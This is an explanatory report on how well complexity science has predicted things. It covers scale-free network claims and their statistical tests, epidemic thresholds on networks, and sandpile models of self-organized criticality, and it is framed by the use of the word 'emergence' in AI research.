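# The predictive track record of complexity science and what it implies for talk of emergence in AI

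## What is complexity science, and what would count as a successful prediction?

Complexity science is the study of systems whose collective behaviour comes from many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, brains, power grids and stock markets. Its tools come largely from computer simulation and from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motions of its atoms. The field took its present shape in the 1980s, and many of its founders hoped to find laws that would hold across physics, biology and society. AI researchers have since borrowed its central word, emergence, for abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. How much to trust the word in AI depends partly on how well complexity science has predicted the behaviour of other systems.

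In *How can the study of complexity transform our understanding of the world?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2014) borrows an example from the ecologist Nigel Franks. A hundred army ants on a flat surface will walk in circles until they die of exhaustion. Half a million together act almost as a single, fairly clever animal, though no ant directs the others or has a plan for the whole group. Complexity scientists call this self-organization, and they suspect that something similar happens among neurons, immune cells and traders.

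### From "More Is Different" to Santa Fe

Complexity science takes its slogan from *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a paper that predates the field. The physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern atoms, cells and minds, but denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct everything else.

Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule from a living thing, with about 40 atoms, never flips and so keeps its handedness, even though the underlying laws are the same for left-handed and right-handed forms. Size alone has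 produced a lasting property that the symmetry of the laws does not suggest. Anderson's other example is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

Anderson was more cautious than many who later quoted him. He wrote that there might be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physics and chemistry and how it appears in biology and culture. He thought that building up from the parts would be almost impossible in general, but that people could still learn a great deal by taking wholes apart.

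The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, which became the field's hub, were more hopeful. George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had long wanted physical science to help with human affairs, and in 1982 he started weekly discussions with senior colleagues. They incorporated the institute in May 1984, and two workshops that autumn drew about 60 invited scientists, including Anderson. In *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account of its early years, German writes that one founder wanted an endowment of $300 million, but the whole budget for 1985 was $83,000.

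In *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015), Petter Holme and Fredrik Liljeros describe complexity science as partly a social movement that brought together researchers on artificial life, fractals, chaos and adaptive systems, whose topics were marginal elsewhere. They find that these researchers had no agreed definition of "complexity" but shared the goal of finding general principles of organization that apply beyond any one science.

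### Emergence, phase transitions and power laws

A litre of water holds roughly 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and following them individually would require the position and momentum of each. Engineers instead work with pressure, density and flow speed, and lose almost no accuracy. For slow, smooth flow through a pipe, for instance, doubling the radius lets sixteen times as much water through at the same pressure difference, and the calculation uses no facts about individual molecules.

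Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use fluids as their model case of emergence. A system shows emergence in this coarse-graining sense when a few new variables are enough to describe and predict its large-scale behaviour without tracking the parts. Such emergence doesn't have to be sudden, and it makes a system easier to predict. AI papers often use the word in nearly the opposite way, only for abilities that nobody could extrapolate. Whether good large-scale variables exist has to be established separately for each system. Krakauer and colleagues note that economists also use a few aggregates, such as unemployment and interest rates, but concede that the resulting theories are imperfect.

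Some large systems do change abruptly. Cooling water from 20°C to 10°C alters it very little, while cooling it from 1°C to −1°C turns it to ice. A phase transition is a sharp change of this sort in a system's large-scale state as some condition passes a critical value. Iron loses its permanent magnetism when its temperature T rises past a critical value T_c, about 770°C. Just below that point the magnetization M follows a simple rule:

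M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The exponent β is the same for whole families of materials with quite different chemistry, and some magnets even share it with fluids. This finding made a general science of complex systems look possible, because the details of the parts don't affect the exponent. But it holds for enormous numbers of near-identical parts. Anderson noted that the transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and a society or an ecosystem is far from that limit.

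The rule for iron is also a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Complexity scientists most often apply the term to the sizes of events. If the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to 1/x², doubling x divides that chance by four, however large x already is. Under a bell curve, the chance falls much faster. Moving from five to ten standard deviations above the average divides it by more than ten thousand trillion. A forecaster who assumes a bell curve where a power law holds will therefore treat rare catastrophes as impossible.

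In AI, a scaling law is a fitted formula, often a power law, that relates a language model's loss or test scores to its size, data or training compute. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is its average error at that task, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models.

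### Four kinds of prediction

People who argue about whether complexity science "predicts" anything often mean different things by the word. Some of its claims describe how often events of different sizes occur. Mitchell holds that losses in tightly connected systems such as financial markets follow long-tailed curves, which make extreme losses far more likely than a bell curve does, and that risk models built this way would have given a crash like that of 2008 a higher probability. She made this claim after the crash, and it gives no date for any crash.

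Another kind of claim is about what will happen if a condition changes. The classic example from older physics is the ideal gas law, which lets us calculate how much the pressure in a sealed container will rise if we heat it. Complexity research has produced some claims of this kind too. Phelan's *What Is Complexity Science, Really?* cites work from 1992 in which researchers induced an irregular heartbeat and then used chaos theory to control it. Such claims are valuable because people can act on them, and because a failed intervention is hard to explain away.

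Another kind of prediction is a forecast of the size or date of a single event, such as a magnitude 7 earthquake near a named city next year or a recession beginning in the spring. This is what the public usually means by prediction, and the field has promised it less often than its popular reputation suggests. Attempts to find a simple chaotic equation behind the stock market were aimed at this kind of prediction. Phelan reports that the physicist Doyne Farmer and others looked for such an equation for several years without success.

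Finally, a theory may predict that something cannot be predicted. The standard illustration is the logistic equation, a toy model of an animal population, in which x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r sets the growth rate:

xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ (1 − xₜ)

With r set to 4, a small error in the starting value doubles, on average, at every step. An error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps, and measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 10 steps. Yet the equation determines exactly how often the population will visit each level over a long run. So a system's state on a given day can be impossible to forecast even when its long-run statistics are entirely predictable. Claims of unpredictability are easily abused as excuses, but they can be tested if they specify a horizon like this one, because a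 single forecaster who reliably predicts beyond it would refute them.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass exactly through any ten data points and still badly miss the eleventh. Simulations of societies and ecosystems often have far more than ten parameters, and their builders usually know what the result should look like before they start. Both make it easier to match known data without predicting new data well. Out-of-sample forecasts, which are scored on data that nobody used to build or tune the model, remove most of this advantage, and publishing the forecast before the event removes nearly all of it.

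Even then a high score may mean little. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning is right 90% of the time, and an elaborate model that is right 88% of the time is worse than useless. The lazy forecast is a baseline, a simple rival that a model must beat to show skill. One common measure of skill is

1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, zero for a model that only matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse. The right rival depends on the claim. For a date it may be the long-run average rate of such events; for the effect of an intervention it is whatever the established discipline would have said anyway. A claimed power law should have to beat other long-tailed curves, since beating a bell curve is often easy.

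Phelan, a management scholar, used the philosophy of science to make much the same point. He followed Karl Popper in noting that astrologers can also find confirmations, so a test is worth something only if the theory could have failed it. He also took from Imre Lakatos the requirement that a healthy research programme keep producing novel predictions. He thought much work on artificial life and adaptive systems fell short because researchers built simulations that looked like a flock or a market but didn't compare them with measurements. He did count the fit of power laws to earthquakes and city sizes as progress, though by his own standard a fit to existing data is not a novel prediction.

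Another reason a distribution's shape is weak evidence on its own is that unrelated quantities can share it. *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) gives the example of IQ scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, which may both follow a bell curve, though nobody infers a common cause. In the same article, the Santa Fe researcher James Crutchfield says a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics.

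### Who gets the credit

John Horgan, then a senior writer at Scientific American, made what is still the best-known case against complexity science. He judged the field by its leaders' own claims. The computer scientist John Holland had said in a lecture that economies, immune systems and computer networks were all "complex adaptive systems", with general principles that would point towards solutions for trade imbalances, AIDS and mental illness. The physicist Per Bak told Horgan that economics, psychology and evolutionary biology would become hard sciences "in the next years", as particle physics had. Bak's prediction had a rough date, and three decades later it has not come true.

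Several of the people Horgan quoted were insiders. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and took it for a model of that thing. Mitchell said she did not know what a unified theory would mean. By 2014 she was describing complexity as a community of scientists, not yet a unified science. The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. In a later Scientific American blog post, *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, Horgan placed the field in a longer cycle of boom and bust that ran from cybernetics through catastrophe theory to chaos. He added that faster computers had not brought the precise models that enthusiasts expected.

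Against the promise of unification Horgan's case seems to me-free of serious rebuttal.

Horgan's case against the promise of unification has met no serious rebuttal. His case against the field's individual predictions is weaker, because his article reports many opinions and few tests. Horgan also relied on an argument by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues that nobody can verify a numerical model of an open natural system. If that were a reason to dismiss models, it would also be a reason to dismiss weather forecasts, which people trust because they are checked against the actual weather every day.

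The dispute came up again in Ammann (2023), *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong between Nora Ammann, who has worked to bring researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Habryka began from the view that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". He had several times worked hard to understand papers from the Santa Fe circle and concluded that they had no real content. More fundamentally, he argued that fields advance when their members share a method for settling questions, as experimenters and mathematicians do, and he worried that much interdisciplinary work starts without one.

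Ammann conceded that some work under the label is hollow, and she declined to defend complex systems research as a scientific field as such. But in her view the better work shares methods inherited from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems, and these are enough for researchers to catch one another's errors. On her account, the field was distinctive in organizing itself around methods of inquiry instead of a subject such as cells or markets.

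Other defenders go further and say that the field's successes are hard to see because other disciplines absorb them. A good model of contagion on a network comes to be counted as epidemiology, and a good model of traffic as physics. Critics see the same pattern and suggest that if the best papers never need the words "complexity" or "emergence", the concepts may have contributed nothing. Neither side can settle this by listing famous results, because the question is whether the work would have happened without the field. Comparing several methods on the same problem, scored the same way, would help more than further argument about labels.

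Without a rule for what belongs to complexity science, the field could claim every success and disown every failure. This report counts a result as complexity science's own if it meets two conditions. First, the claim must come from people working under the label or with the models it made popular, which include sandpiles, growing networks, cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple rules) and agent-based models (simulations that give rules to individual people or firms). Second, the claim must depend on how the parts interact, in a way that the older theory of the home discipline did not already supply. The author's department and the journal's title don't matter. The theory of magnets therefore stays with physics, and the standard epidemic equations of the 1920s stay with epidemiology, but an epidemic forecast from a simulation of individual people's contacts is part of complexity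 science's record whether it succeeds or fails. Later redefinitions of the field don't change what counts. Some researchers now confine the subject to systems that carry an internal model of their surroundings, which would exclude a hurricane and presumably a sandpile too, but Bak's sandpile was a leading candidate for the field's general theory in 1995, so its record is included.

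## Are real networks built as network science predicted?

Network science made one of complexity science's boldest universal claims, which researchers have since tested on nearly a thousand real networks. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as web pages joined by hyperlinks, people joined by friendships, or proteins joined by chemical interactions. A node's degree is its number of links, and the degree distribution is the fraction of nodes with each degree.

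For decades the standard model of a network was the random graph of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Most nodes in a random graph have close to the average number of links. If the average is 4, only about one node in a hundred million has 20 or more.

*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) reported that the number of links per node in several real networks roughly follows a power law. The fraction of web pages with k incoming links fell roughly as k^−γ, with γ about 2.1. The reported exponents were 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together, 3 for citations of scientific papers and about 4 for the power grid of the western United States. Barabási and Albert called such networks scale-free because a power law has the same form at every scale, so no number of links is typical.

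The two physicists wrote that the pattern held "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". They expected it to extend far beyond their examples, perhaps to genetic networks that nobody had yet mapped in detail, so part of their claim was a prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) traces the claim's appeal to statistical physics, where power laws had already been key to explaining phase transitions.

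### How growth and popularity give a power law

Barabási and Albert's model starts with a few nodes and adds one more at every step. Each new node links to m existing nodes, and under a rule called preferential attachment, the chance of linking to a given node is proportional to that node's degree. For example, a new web page is more likely to link to a famous page than to an obscure one.

The degree distribution follows in a few lines. After t steps the network has about mt links, and every link has two ends, so all the degrees add up to 2mt. A node with degree k therefore gains, on average, m × k/(2mt) links per step:

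dk/dt = k/(2t)

A node that joined at step s with m links has, by step t,

k = m √(t/s)

so the oldest nodes become the hubs. To have more than k links, a node must have joined before step m²t/k². Nodes join at a steady rate, so the fraction that joined early enough is m²/k². The fraction with exactly k links is the slope of that curve, which falls as the third power:

P(k) = 2m²/k³

If m is 3, the average degree is 6, yet one node in a hundred has more than 30 links and one in ten thousand has more than 300.

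Barabási and Albert then removed the ingredients one at a time. Large degrees became exponentially rare when new nodes had no preference for popular ones. Without growth, the degree distribution kept changing until every node was linked to every other. They concluded that a lasting power law needs both ingredients. *Emergent scale-free networks* (Lynn, Holmes and Palmer, 2024) has since produced scale-free structure without growth, by letting links detach from random nodes and reattach partly by popularity. New nodes also don't need information about which nodes are popular. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) shows that it is enough to pick a node at random and link to one of its neighbours, since a node with many links is the neighbour of many others.

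*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces preferential attachment to earlier work on "cumulative advantage", including a 1976 model by Derek de Solla Price. The claim that it shapes nearly every kind of network was new in 1999. The 2024 work also notes that people often take a power law in the data as evidence for preferential attachment, though other mechanisms give power laws too. The simple model gives an exponent of exactly 3, while the measured ones ran from 2.1 to 4. Barabási and Albert could adjust the model to match the measured exponents, but they had already seen them, so the match was not a successful prediction.

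### Nearly a thousand networks

Early researchers usually plotted the degree distribution on logarithmic axes and accepted a power law if the line looked straight. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, calls this method inexact and prone to bias. Better statistical tools became available in 2009, and Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied them to 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life.

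A power law may hold only for the larger degrees, so the procedure first estimates where that tail begins. For each possible cutoff, it finds the exponent that makes the observed degrees above the cutoff most probable, then measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted curves. It keeps the cutoff with the smallest gap. A goodness-of-fit test then estimates how often data from a true power law would stray at least as far from the fit, and rejects the power law if the result is below 10%.

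A power law may pass this test while another curve fits better. Broido and Clauset therefore fitted four other curves to the same tail and compared how probable the data were under each curve. The most important alternative was the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. It can also have a long tail, and it's easy to mistake for a power law in a network of ordinary size.

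Some networks have several degree distributions. A citation network, for instance, has one for citations received and another for references given. Broido and Clauset split each such network's data set into simple graphs, tested each graph and graded the data set by the share of its graphs that passed. About 28% of the data sets were maps of growing fungi and slime moulds, which few people would have expected to be scale-free, so the table also gives the results without them.

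| Grade | Requirement | All networks | Without fungal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | In at least half the graphs, no rival beats the power law | 46% | 65% |
| Weakest | In at least half the graphs, the test doesn't reject the power law | 29% | 40% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 27% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 10% | 13% |
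| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of graphs and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% | 5% |

The remaining 49% of networks met the criteria for neither Super-Weak nor Weakest, and more than half of these were fungal. Some accounts still use figures from the 2018 preprint. *Scale-free Networks Are Rare*, Northwestern University's summary of the preprint, gives 4% of data sets with the strongest possible evidence of scale-free structure and 52% with the weakest possible. The published paper also gives 4% for the strongest evidence, but places 29% in the grade called Weakest and 46% in the looser Super-Weak grade.

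In direct comparisons, the log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, while the test could not decide between them in the other 40%. Broido and Clauset's headline figure, that the log-normal fits as well or better in 88%, includes these undecided cases, which makes the result sound more decisive than it is. Even the exponential, which has no long tail, fit better than the power law in 41% of networks and worse in 33%. No social network reached the Strong category, compared with 28% of technological ones. Smith, Kim and Walker (2021), in *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, applied the same methods to biochemistry and again found few scale-free networks.

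### Is the test fair?

Barabási answered the preprint in March 2018 with a commentary called *Love is All You Need*. His main argument was that nobody should expect a pure power law. By 2001, theorists had worked out how ageing nodes, deleted links and differences in attractiveness change the distribution of degrees, often producing a power law that drops off exponentially at very high degrees. The preprint found that this shape fitted better than a pure power law for 51% of networks (56% in the published version), and Barabási took that as support for his theory.

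He is right that these corrections came long before the test. But a power law with a cutoff includes the plain power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and its success against the plain version is weak support for any mechanism. The corrected theory also allows stretched exponentials, logarithmic corrections and exponents from 2 to 8. Hardly any long-tailed distribution could count against it, so it is far less informative than the 1999 claim.

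Barabási's technical objection was stronger. Broido and Clauset had tried their method on simulated networks, and in the preprint no network grown by preferential attachment reached the Strongest grade, while about half of the Erdős–Rényi random graphs passed as Weakest. He blamed the splitting of data sets. The number of citations papers receive may follow a power law even though journals limit the length of reference lists, but the method counts both distributions toward the grade. The published paper includes a more lenient version in which a single passing graph is enough. Under that version, simulated directed networks grown by preferential attachment reach the top grade, as they should, but only 18% of real networks do. This answers most of the objection about the top grade, but the Weakest grade remains poor evidence of scale-free structure if random graphs can earn it so easily.

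Holme takes a middle position. He says one camp treats a scale-free network as an ideal that a real network would approach if it kept growing forever by the same rules, while the other asks whether the actual, finite network follows a power law. He suggests keeping both ideas under separate names, which would settle some of the dispute. But he concedes that nobody can make the extrapolation for a network whose growth is undocumented, so the ideal version can't be tested on such networks.

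*Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, November 2026) analyses a problem with the fitting procedure itself. Degrees are whole numbers, so many nodes tie at the cutoff, and one common version of the procedure can keep some of the tied nodes and discard the rest. Wang proved that in networks grown by preferential attachment, the automatic cutoff leaves a systematic error about as large as the random error, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Wang also refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9% of them, moving the cutoff within a single tie moved the exponent across 3, the theoretical boundary between finite and infinite variance. In 10.6%, two standard fitting methods gave exponents on opposite sides of that boundary.

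Broido and Clauset's method keeps tied nodes together, which avoids the first problem but doesn't remove all of the bias. A single fitted exponent is therefore a poor basis for classifying a borderline network. Even if every disputed case were resolved in favour of a power law, most networks would still not qualify as Strong.

A more direct test of preferential attachment, which Barabási also recommends, is to measure whether nodes in a growing network gain links at a rate proportional to their degree. The evidence is good for scientific citations, as Broido and Clauset accept. The simple model fails for sexual contacts. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* describes a Norwegian survey in which people gained new partners at a rate proportional to their number of past partners raised to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. Barabási and Albert's simulations gave a power law only when that exponent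 was 1.

### The internet's missing Achilles heel

A theory of network structure is more useful if it predicts how interference will affect the network. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, derived such a prediction from scale-free structure. They removed nodes from simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and measured the average distance between those that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random left the distance unchanged, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance.

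Albert and colleagues repeated the experiment on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. When they removed about 3% of the nodes, again starting with the best connected, the network began to break into pieces. They concluded that the internet tolerates frequent router failures but is highly vulnerable to an attack on its hubs.

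The nodes on their map, however, were autonomous systems rather than routers. An autonomous system is a whole network under one operator, such as an internet provider. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, looked at the routers themselves, starting with Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network that published its exact design. Fast long-distance links connected Abilene's routers in 11 cities, and each router had only a few connections. Routers with many connections existed only at the edges, where they served local users. Doyle and colleagues found the same arrangement in regional and commercial networks.

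Engineering constraints explain why designers don't build router networks around highly connected central hubs. A router can process only so much traffic per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Long cables are expensive, so designers tend to merge traffic near the edge of the network and carry it over a small number of lines. A central hub with hundreds of connections would have slow links and need many long, expensive cables.

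Doyle and colleagues then built two small model networks with the same list of degrees. One had its high-degree routers in the centre, as preferential attachment tends to produce, and the other followed Abilene's design. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. Even when heavily damaged by the loss of its most important routers, it outperformed the undamaged hub-centred network. Since the two networks had the same degree distribution but behaved in opposite ways, we can't tell from the degree distribution whether a network is fragile.

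They used toy models, and their paper doesn't overturn the calculations for the map of autonomous systems. But Albert and colleagues had used those calculations to explain why router failures rarely cause global outages, and routers don't have the claimed weakness. Even for autonomous systems, degrees aren't the only thing that matters. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compares three such maps with altered versions and finds that clustering and the links among hubs also affect how well a network survives an attack. Doyle and colleagues located the internet's real fragility in its protocols, which attackers can exploit with worms, spam and floods of traffic. Network engineers already knew this, but defenders who relied on the scale-free theory would have looked for the weakness in the wrong place.

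### Epidemics without a threshold

The other famous consequence concerns disease. In standard epidemic theory an infection dies out if it spreads too slowly, and the critical rate is the epidemic threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied a model in which nodes recover and can then catch the infection again. The spreading rate λ is the rate of infection across a link divided by the rate of recovery. Their approximation puts the threshold at

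λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of the squared degrees. The square appears because a person with many contacts is more likely to catch the infection and also passes it to more people.

Suppose everyone in a town has 4 contacts. The mean is 4 and the mean square is 16, so the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If instead 99 of every 100 people have 3 contacts and the other has 103, the mean is still 4, but the mean square is 115 and the threshold falls to 4/115, or about 0.035. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less, the mean square is infinite and the threshold is zero, so an infection can persist however weakly it spreads.

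Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this to explain a puzzle about computer viruses. Records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed that the surviving strains lasted for many months while infecting very few machines. In the older models, this was possible only if every virus happened to spread at a rate just above the threshold. In a model without a threshold, low and persistent infection is normal. The explanation was elegant, but it accounted for data they already had.

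Real networks are finite, and a year later, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold for a network of N nodes. With an exponent of 3 and at least m links per node, it is about 2/(m ln N). For m = 3 and a million nodes this gives 0.048, compared with 0.167 in a network that has the same average number of links but no variation between nodes. Ten billion nodes would lower it only to 0.029. So the threshold doesn't vanish in practice, but a model that ignores differences in degree puts it far too high. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that the error can reach a factor of ten or more.

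The epidemic threshold can also be zero in networks that aren't scale-free. In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that when people can be reinfected, the threshold falls to zero for any power-law exponent, as long as the largest degree keeps growing with the network. They wrote that the result "has nothing to do with the scale-free nature of the degree distribution". But if infection leaves people immune, the threshold stays positive for exponents above 3.

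An influential Swedish survey of 2,810 adults reported a scale-free network of sexual contacts, but with an exponent slightly above 3, according to *The Impact of Non-Pathogenic Bacteria on the Spread of Virulence and Resistance Genes*. In *Epidemic thresholds across sexual behavior groups in the UK Biobank*, Arutkin and Vallée (2026) used the lifetime partner counts of 405,740 British volunteers. They calculated the critical chance of transmission per partnership with the version of the formula for infections that leave people immune, ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). The last column below applies this formula to an imaginary group in which everyone has the mean number of partners.

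| Group | Mean partners | Mean square | Threshold | Threshold if all were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with only male partners | 4.5 | 87 | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| Women with female partners | 15.2 | 2,275 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Men with only female partners | 8.6 | 1,681 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Men with male partners | 78.0 | 228,398 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |

In the first three groups, a log-normal or stretched exponential distribution fit the counts better than a power law. Among men with male partners, the power law fit better than those distributions but still failed the goodness-of-fit test. All the thresholds are above zero, but they are 5 to 40 times lower than estimates based on the averages alone.

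These figures are rough because lifetime counts ignore when partnerships took place, and because a few very large answers, often round numbers, dominate the mean square. Arutkin and Vallée treat their thresholds as an index of susceptibility, not as literal values for any disease. When they dropped the round numbers, the mean square for men with only female partners fell by half and that group's threshold rose to 0.008. The order of the groups hardly changed, and the threshold for men with male partners stayed far below the rest.

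### Unequal degrees

Many real networks have far more unequal degrees than a random graph, and this part of the original discovery has held up. Barabási's reply compares a set of well-known networks with random graphs, and in all but one the real network has the larger spread of degrees. The exception is the power grid, which he now describes as not scale-free, although it was one of the four main examples in 1999. A random graph is an easy baseline to beat, and beating it doesn't establish a power law. For many purposes, whether the distribution is a power law no longer matters. Holme believes most of his colleagues had already come to care more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than about its exact formula.

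Network science deserves only part of the credit for linking unequal degrees to the spread of disease. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani cite epidemiologists' work from 1984 and 1992 for the finding that the epidemic threshold falls as people vary more in their number of contacts. They added the extreme case of a threshold near zero, which led many more researchers to study the tail of the degree distribution.

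The 2022 mpox outbreak shows how much the tail of the distribution of partner numbers can matter. *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (Murayama, Pearson and colleagues, 2023) modelled the spread of mpox among men who have sex with men, using a distribution of partner numbers from the team's earlier work. The men with the most partners catch the virus first and then become immune, so the outbreak grows quickly but soon runs out of people who can spread it widely. In the model, cases began to fall once between 0.15% and 0.74% of the men had been infected, depending on how easily the virus passed between partners. If all the men had mixed equally, that would have taken between 55% and 85%. In most of the countries with data, cases peaked when the reported total was between about 0.15% and 0.47% of this population.

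Murayama and colleagues did this work after the peaks, and they accept that vaccination and changes in behaviour may have contributed. But in a model without unequal contacts, those causes would have to explain nearly all of the early decline. They used a Weibull distribution, not a power law. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* also explains the city's epidemic with a heavy-tailed contact network, but leaves open whether the network is scale-free.

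## Did self-organized criticality yield predictions that held up?

Twelve years before Barabási and Albert traced power laws to growth and popularity, the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed a far more general source for them. They argued in *Self-Organized Criticality* that many systems bring themselves to a critical point, whereas a magnet reaches one only if someone sets its temperature exactly. Their best-known illustration was a pile of sand.

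### Avalanches on a small grid

The model is a grid of squares that hold grains. (Strictly, the number of grains on a square represents how steep the pile is there, but grains are easier to picture.) A square with four grains topples, sending one to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge disappear. Once everything is still, another grain lands on a square chosen at random.

On the grid below, a new grain has just raised the middle square from three to four.

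```
start      1 toppling   3 topplings   4 topplings
1 3 2      1 4 2        2 0 4         2 1 0
2 4 3      3 0 4        3 2 0         3 2 1
0 1 2      0 2 2        0 2 3         0 2 3
```

The middle square topples and brings the squares above it and to its right up to four grains. Both of those topple, and together they bring the top right corner to four, so it topples too. In total, four grains leave the grid. If the new grain had landed in the bottom left corner instead, no square would have toppled.

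On a nearly empty grid most grains stay where they land, so the pile grows. On a very full one, avalanches often reach the edge and the pile loses grains. The pile therefore settles between these extremes without tuning, however full it starts. Bak and colleagues started with overloaded grids of 50 by 50 squares, let them settle and then disturbed single squares. The number of disturbances that spread to s squares fell roughly as 1/s over about a hundredfold range of sizes. Even this model does not follow a single power law. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) presents simulations in which an exponent of about 1.15 fits the small avalanches and one of about 1.31 fits the large ones.

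The 1987 paper proposed self-organized criticality as the common mechanism behind coastlines and mountain landscapes, whose shapes look similar at many scales, and behind "1/f noise", a pattern in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Physicists had found such noise in electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the light of stars. A longer paper by the same three physicists, *Self-organized criticality* (1988), added that systems of the relevant type are common in biology and even in the social sciences. Pruessner, in *The Physics of Fractals*, credits the 1987 paper with "making emergence ubiquitous".

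Bak and colleagues also wrote that their arguments "do not depend on the details of the physical system at hand". Experimenters could test that.

### Real sand and real rice

Jaeger, Liu and Nagel (1989), in *Relaxation at the Angle of Repose*, slowly turned a drum partly filled with grains, so that the surface grew steeper until it gave way. They found large slides of a typical size at fairly regular intervals, rather than avalanches of all sizes. The toppling rule leaves out momentum, which keeps a slope sliding until it is a few degrees shallower than the angle at which it failed. The pile then has to build up again before the next large slide.

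Frette and colleagues (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, fed rice slowly into the narrow gap between two vertical plates and measured the energy each avalanche released. With long grains, the energies followed a power law, as the theory predicted, but with rounder grains the avalanches had a characteristic size instead. The researchers concluded that self-organized criticality was less universal than its inventors had supposed, because it depended on how the grains lost energy as they moved.

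The rice experiment supported the idea that a physical system can organize itself into a critical state. But it clearly contradicted the claim that details don't matter, which physicists had relied on to apply the model to systems as different as sandpiles and stars. Theorists found the same sensitivity to details in computer simulations. Marković and Gros report that the critical behaviour can change or vanish if toppling depends on the slope between squares instead of the height of each square.

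### Can anyone predict an earthquake?

Earthquakes looked like a better case for the theory than sand. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) write that the theory should apply when something drives a system slowly, the system's parts respond only past a threshold, and interactions between the parts dominate its behavior. Faults seem to fit, since plate motion loads them over centuries, they slip in seconds, and each slip shifts stress onto the surrounding rock. Watkins and colleagues add that a version of the sandpile had already appeared in 1986 as a model of earthquakes.

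The sizes fit too. The number N of earthquakes in a region with magnitude M or more follows the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where a depends on how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. Each extra unit of magnitude then makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Between January 2013 and August 2018, leaving out a short gap in 2016, California had 169 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more and 13 of magnitude 4.95 or more, according to Bayona, Serafini and colleagues' *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"*. The law would give about 17, which is well within chance of 13. One unit of magnitude also means about 32 times as much energy, so the number of earthquakes that release more than energy E falls as E^(−2/3), a power law. Seismologists had known this since the 1940s. Self-organized criticality could explain the law but had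 come too late to predict it.

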